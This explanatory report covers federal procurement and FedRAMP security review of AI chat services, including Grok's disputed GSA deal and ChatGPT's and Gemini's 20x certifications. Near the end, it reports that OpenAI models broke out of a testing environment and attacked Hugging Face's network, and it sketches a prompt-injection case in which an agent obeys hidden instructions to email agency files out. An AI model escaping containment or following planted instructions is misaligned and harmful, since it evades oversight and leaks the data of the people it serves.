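xAI had been expecting a OneGov deal like its competitors', but the plan fell through after those posts, according to Wired's reporting, which FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* recounts. Grok also disappeared from the reseller's list of products for government buyers, then returned before GSA signed the September agreement.

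A GSA official told FedScoop that in the meantime the agency's AI safety team, with help from GSA data scientists, had tried to reproduce the reported problems in Grok 3 and Grok 4, tested for systematic bias and looked for the root cause. The official said the chief data officer's office then decided that Grok 4 was acceptable within the safety team's guidelines, and that monitoring would continue.

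In August, more than 30 advocacy groups asked OMB to bar Grok, arguing that it violated President Trump's July 2025 order against ideological bias in AI the government buys. FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal* reports that they wrote again in October, asking OMB to suspend Grok's deployment and saying that GSA should at least publish its assessment.

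The second letter relied heavily on Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had told senators that a model would violate the order if it "wasn't truth-seeking or accurate". The groups went too far in presenting this as an admission about Grok, since Kratsios was answering a general question and didn't say that Grok had failed the test. Their request for GSA's results was stronger, because without those results outsiders can't tell whether the posts came from one bad instruction or from a problem in the model itself.

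A third letter, in February 2026, added complaints about sexually exploitative outputs. On 27 February, GSA's page of AI offers listed Gemini and ChatGPT but not Grok, although the xAI agreement had more than a year left.

### Grok's security review

In July 2025, before there was a deal for Grok, House Oversight Committee Democrats Robert Garcia and Stephen Lynch wrote to GSA about signs that it was preparing to use the product. They worried that agencies might adopt it "without following legally mandated procedures that protect privacy and cybersecurity", according to FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok’s use in government*. They asked about FedRAMP and a separate cybersecurity certification for defense contractors. They also requested GSA's communications with xAI and the names and financial disclosures of the GSA staff evaluating the company's models.

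GSA's tests of Grok's answers don't show whether the product is secure, because a chatbot can give accurate, neutral answers while its maker stores the conversations carelessly. Good security also doesn't prevent a chatbot from giving antisemitic answers.

The September agreement did little to clarify whether Grok had security clearance. It offered an upgrade to subscriptions that GSA called "aligned" with FedRAMP, a weaker term than "authorized". Carahsoft's *Procure xAI Grok Enterprise through GSA OneGov* cites SOC 2 Type 2, a standard under which a private auditor checks a company's security controls over a period of time. Many businesses accept it from their suppliers, but it doesn't replace a federal authorization.

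In April 2026 the Department of Agriculture (USDA) became xAI's sponsor for a FedRAMP review of Grok Enterprise for Government at the High level. USDA said it planned to use Grok for a range of applications, according to Fast Company's *Agriculture Department plans to use Grok, despite growing concerns over the chatbot* (2026). FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reported that xAI has to satisfy more than 400 security controls, and that the accounting firm Schellman estimates the process can take a couple of years. On that estimate, xAI would finish in 2028, about a year after its 42-cent offer ends.

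Agencies have not waited for Grok to receive security clearance before trying it. By April 2026, an Energy Department laboratory was testing it for research and for writing documents, and HHS, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management were using it to varying degrees.

Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that a FedRAMP authorization for Grok would "undermine public trust" in how the government adopts AI, citing Grok's biased answers. Her worry is reasonable, because many people would take the authorization as a general endorsement. But FedRAMP reviews how a service protects information, so the decision to reject Grok for bias belongs to OMB and the agencies that buy it, not to FedRAMP.

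In late November 2026, FedRAMP still listed xAI's application as in process with its sponsoring agency. The entry had not changed status since 10 April and showed no ATO letters from any agency, including USDA.

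## The faster FedRAMP route for AI chat services

FedRAMP 20x is a newer route to approval that doesn't require an agency sponsor. In August 2025 FedRAMP moved AI chat services ahead of other products on this route, and the purchasing deals GSA was signing that month helped vendors qualify. ChatGPT and Gemini already have 20x approvals, while xAI is waiting for FedRAMP to review Grok through an agency sponsor. xAI probably couldn't have used 20x, because it wants approval at the High level, which 20x doesn't offer yet.

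### How 20x works

FedRAMP calls the traditional review a "point-in-time assessment" based mainly on paperwork. Cloud companies change their systems constantly, so the vendor's file can soon be out of date.

20x replaces most of this paperwork with Key Security Indicators, a list of results that a secure service should be able to demonstrate. For example, a vendor on the traditional route might submit several pages about its multi-factor login policy, with screenshots. On the 20x route, it might run a program every day that checks all its administrator accounts and flags any that accept a password alone. The vendor has to show that the protection works, but has some freedom in how to do so.

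The assessment firm Schellman (2026) explains that the evidence is meant to be machine-readable. OpenAI's package for ChatGPT lists which parts of the service the review covers, which features agencies can use and which protections they must supply themselves. It also contains the evidence and test results, and agencies can read it in OpenAI's online portal.

Vendors still have work to do after approval. FedRAMP's *The Work Continues* (2025) lists 11 standards and policies for the Moderate version of 20x. Among other things, vendors must keep testing their systems, share the results with agencies, recommend secure settings and report significant changes. FedRAMP said explicitly that these rules applied, because "far too many potential participants" hadn't read them.

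FedRAMP 20x drops the requirements for an agency sponsor, long written descriptions and a yearly manual assessment. Each agency must still issue its own authority to operate (ATO).

Normally, an independent company still assesses the vendor's evidence. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, the first 20x pilot showed that these assessors would have to change their methods, because they were used to auditing one control at a time against a minimum standard. The vendors' submissions ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing".

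FedRAMP did the assessor's job itself for the first AI chat services, which FedRAMP (2025) said had never happened before. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* lists FedRAMP as the "independent assessor" of Gemini for Government. FedRAMP is independent of Google, but it also makes the final decision and is part of GSA, which negotiated Gemini's price.

### The AI priority rule

On 12 August 2025, six days after the OpenAI deal, the Chief Information Officers Council, a group of agencies' technology chiefs, wrote to the FedRAMP Board, the federal officials who oversee FedRAMP. According to GSA, the council "urgently requested" priority for AI chat services that federal workers would use routinely. The Board voted to recommend the change, and the rule took effect on 18 August.

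FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria, all of which a service has to meet:

1. It has the features a large organisation needs, such as single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of accounts, different permissions for different staff, and usage analytics.
2. It keeps each customer's data separate. Anything a model learns from a customer's data stays with that customer unless the customer agrees otherwise.
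3. At least five of the 24 largest federal agencies want it, or the CIO Council has specifically recommended it.
4. Agencies can buy it through the Multiple Award Schedule.
5. The vendor can meet the 20x requirements within two months of getting priority.

The fourth criterion has a practical purpose unrelated to security. FedRAMP has few staff and shouldn't spend their time on products that agencies can't easily buy. But the criterion also meant that GSA's purchasing decisions helped determine which products got a faster security review.

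GSA had put ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the schedule 13 days before the rule took effect, so all three already met this criterion. The rule did not require a one-dollar price, but the low prices probably helped them meet the third criterion, because an agency risks little by asking for a product that costs a dollar.

GSA's purchasing rule accepts AI vendors that are still "in the process" of getting FedRAMP approval. A vendor could therefore join the schedule (MAS) first and then use its place there to qualify for a faster FedRAMP review. When GSA announced a later OneGov deal, it said that "aligning FedRAMP and MAS pathways" could attract commercial AI companies.

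The connection could also hurt a vendor. Anthropic was off the schedule from late February to early April 2026 because of its dispute with the Trump administration, so Claude would have failed the fourth criterion during those five weeks, however secure it was.

Vendors with priority got extra time and help as well as a better place in the queue. The ordinary submission period for the first 20x pilot closed on the day the rule took effect, but AI vendors could submit later, with no deadline. FedRAMP promised to give them extra help before submission and, after approval, more help "to encourage adoption". GSA admitted that this would delay FedRAMP's other projects.

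### How long OpenAI's approval took

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list. OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorization by early November 2025, about two months after getting priority. GSA's deputy administrator, Stephen Ehikian, had said the 20x pilot shortened the process "from months to a few weeks".

| Date | Event | Days since the $1 deal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2025 | GSA announces the ChatGPT deal | 0 |
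| 18 August 2025 | The AI priority rule takes effect | 12 |
| 2 September 2025 | FedRAMP gives ChatGPT priority | 27 |
| Early November 2025 | OpenAI's target for Low authorization | About 90 |
| 9 January 2026 | Date on ChatGPT's Marketplace entry | 156 |
| 27 April 2026 | OpenAI announces Moderate authorization | 264 |

The main cause of the delay was probably the federal government shutdown, which lasted from 1 October to 13 November and included OpenAI's target date. During the shutdown, FedRAMP couldn't meet vendors to continue its 20x reviews. It then pushed back every phase of 20x by about three months. On 31 December, GSA still expected the first three Low authorizations for AI services in January (*AI in Action*, 2025).

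The shutdown lasted about six weeks, but OpenAI missed its target by about nine weeks. FedRAMP also lacked capacity. It had received 26 complete applications in the first pilot, more than it expected, and finished reviewing only 13 before the pilot ended in September. Federal News Network reported that FedRAMP had lost half of its $22 million annual budget in January 2025, as well as most of its staff.

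FedRAMP lists ChatGPT as a Class C (Moderate) service, certified "as of 1/9/2026", but 9 January is probably the date of its first approval, at the Low level. FedRAMP granted its first Moderate approvals under 20x on 6 March, according to Knox Systems, a company that sells FedRAMP services. FedRAMP seems to have kept the January date when it raised ChatGPT's level.

Press reports don't quite fit this explanation. On 19 February, Fast Company's *OpenAI, Google, and Perplexity near approval to host AI directly* (2026) cited a source who said the three companies were still "on the verge" of Low approval, but the Marketplace lists earlier approval dates for all three. Either the source had outdated information, or FedRAMP took several weeks to publish its decisions.

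If the January date is right, OpenAI got Low authorization about four months after getting priority, and Moderate after almost eight months. That is slower than GSA promised but faster than the traditional route, which took more than a year on average in 2024. The comparison makes 20x look slightly better than it is, because OpenAI had extra help from FedRAMP and received only a pilot approval.

### Pilot and full certification

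A pilot certification means that a service passed an experimental version of the 20x requirements, while a full certification means that it meets the Consolidated Rules, which FedRAMP published in June 2026. Since 21 October 2026, the FedRAMP Marketplace has labelled pilot certifications so that buyers can distinguish them from full ones.

The AI search company Perplexity has had both kinds. FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* lists the company's product with a Class B (Low) certification dated 1 February 2026. In October, the product became the first with a full Class C certification, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026).

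ChatGPT's certification, by contrast, is still a Class C pilot. Agencies can use it, but they should check how long the certification lasts. In June 2025, FedRAMP (2025) described the first Low pilot authorizations as lasting 12 months.

Gemini for Government has a Class B pilot certification. FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* dates it to 21 January 2026, five months after Google's deal with GSA. If the 12-month limit applies to Gemini, the certification will expire about five weeks before the 47-cent price does.

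Google's new 20x certification is of limited use. Google Cloud says it covers "publicly releasable information with minimal sensitivity", and FedRAMP already lets employees use public chatbots for such information. For more sensitive work, agencies can use Gemini for Government with different settings under Google Cloud's older High authorization. Google now says that authorization covers the product, which it was still working out when it signed the deal. The 20x certification may be simpler for an agency that wants to start with public information, but the High authorization matters more for everyday government work.

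Anthropic is further behind. In late November 2026, FedRAMP listed Anthropic's 20x application as in "initial implementation" and not yet certified, and hadn't assigned it a class. Will reported that nearly 100 products were at this stage. Agencies can still use Claude for Government with sensitive data through Palantir's authorization, so the delay mostly affects those that want Claude Enterprise's features.

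It's hard to tell how much agencies rely on the new certifications. The Marketplace shows one ATO letter for ChatGPT and two for Gemini. FedRAMP says that agencies widely use products with pilot certifications, but that it lacks the data to show this. Some agencies may not be sending FedRAMP copies of their letters, even though the law requires them to.

### What the approved version of ChatGPT lacks

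The FedRAMP edition of ChatGPT has fewer features than the commercial one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* lists several differences:

- It has only the basic chat mode. OpenAI describes a separate "Work mode" as coming soon.
- Web search uses OpenAI's stored copies of pages, so results may be out of date and some pages may be missing.
- The desktop app is available only to some agencies.
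- Programmers can use OpenAI's Codex coding tool from the command line, but only in one exact version and with a special configuration file.

The search limit could cause trouble for staff who deal with current events or new regulations. OpenAI advises them to find the latest source themselves and paste it into the chat.

Agencies that signed up early also can't convert an existing ChatGPT Enterprise workspace into a FedRAMP one. OpenAI can move the users, their conversations and their single sign-on settings to a new workspace once, but the agency has to set up everything else again. An agency that bought ChatGPT for a dollar in August 2025 therefore didn't automatically get an approved product in April 2026.

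New models have arrived quickly, though. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July 2026 and made them available to federal customers a day later, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. The Department of Health and Human Services took longer to make them available to its employees, who got them in late July.

### What FedRAMP does not test

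OpenAI could add new models so quickly because FedRAMP certifies the cloud service around the model. By law, FedRAMP assesses the security of "cloud computing products and services" that process unclassified government information. It checks, for example, who can log in, how the vendor finds and fixes weaknesses, and what happens when the system changes. It doesn't measure how often ChatGPT invents a fact, whether Gemini treats political questions fairly, or how Claude responds to a dangerous request.

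A Class C certificate doesn't show whether a model is likely to attack other computers. Agencies got access to the GPT-5.6 models under ChatGPT's existing certification even though OpenAI models, including the most capable one in that family, had broken out of a testing environment and attacked the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said in July that he didn't want companies with careless security "in the federal marketplace", but he was objecting to how companies protect their systems, which is what FedRAMP oversees.

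The line between security and behaviour is less clear for AI agents. If an agent reads a document containing hidden instructions to email the agency's files to a stranger, and follows them, the agency loses data even though the login system and encryption worked. An agency that wants to connect a chatbot to its email or case files therefore has to test the model as well as read the FedRAMP package.

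### The dispute over speed and scrutiny

The low prices may have led agencies to approve the chat services faster. An agency can't cite its budget as a reason to wait when a product costs a dollar, so its security office comes under pressure to approve it. Pressure also came from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which expected agencies across the government to adopt such tools rapidly, Waterman told the FedRAMP Board in December.

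FedRAMP also sounded eager to help. In December 2025, while it was still reviewing the first three AI services, it announced that it was "on track" to authorize them in January. It said acting as assessor would help in "legitimizing the use of these heavily discounted, available services". An assessor shouldn't talk like this about products it is still assessing. FedRAMP may have examined all three thoroughly, but its public comments made a refusal look unlikely.

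FedRAMP acknowledges that 20x has "at times felt overwhelmingly fast" to many people, especially in government. In a blog post that Will quotes, it replied that the first full 20x certification came more than two years after the White House memorandum that called for a faster process, and over 17 months after GSA announced 20x. Those dates show that FedRAMP took its time designing the new route, but not that it examines each product carefully enough.

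FedRAMP's better argument concerns the evidence it collects. It says the first pilot showed that Key Security Indicators can reveal a service's security "in near real time" and improve on yearly manual assessments. OpenAI similarly says that 20x "did not require choosing between speed and rigor", though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Automated checks can catch a setting that someone changes the day after approval, which a yearly review could miss for months. But an automated check finds only the problems its author thought of, and on this route the vendor usually writes the checks, so the assessor's most important job is to decide whether they cover the right things.

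That takes skilled people, and FedRAMP was short of them when it took on the job for AI services. One way to settle the dispute would be to have a traditional assessor review a service that has passed 20x.
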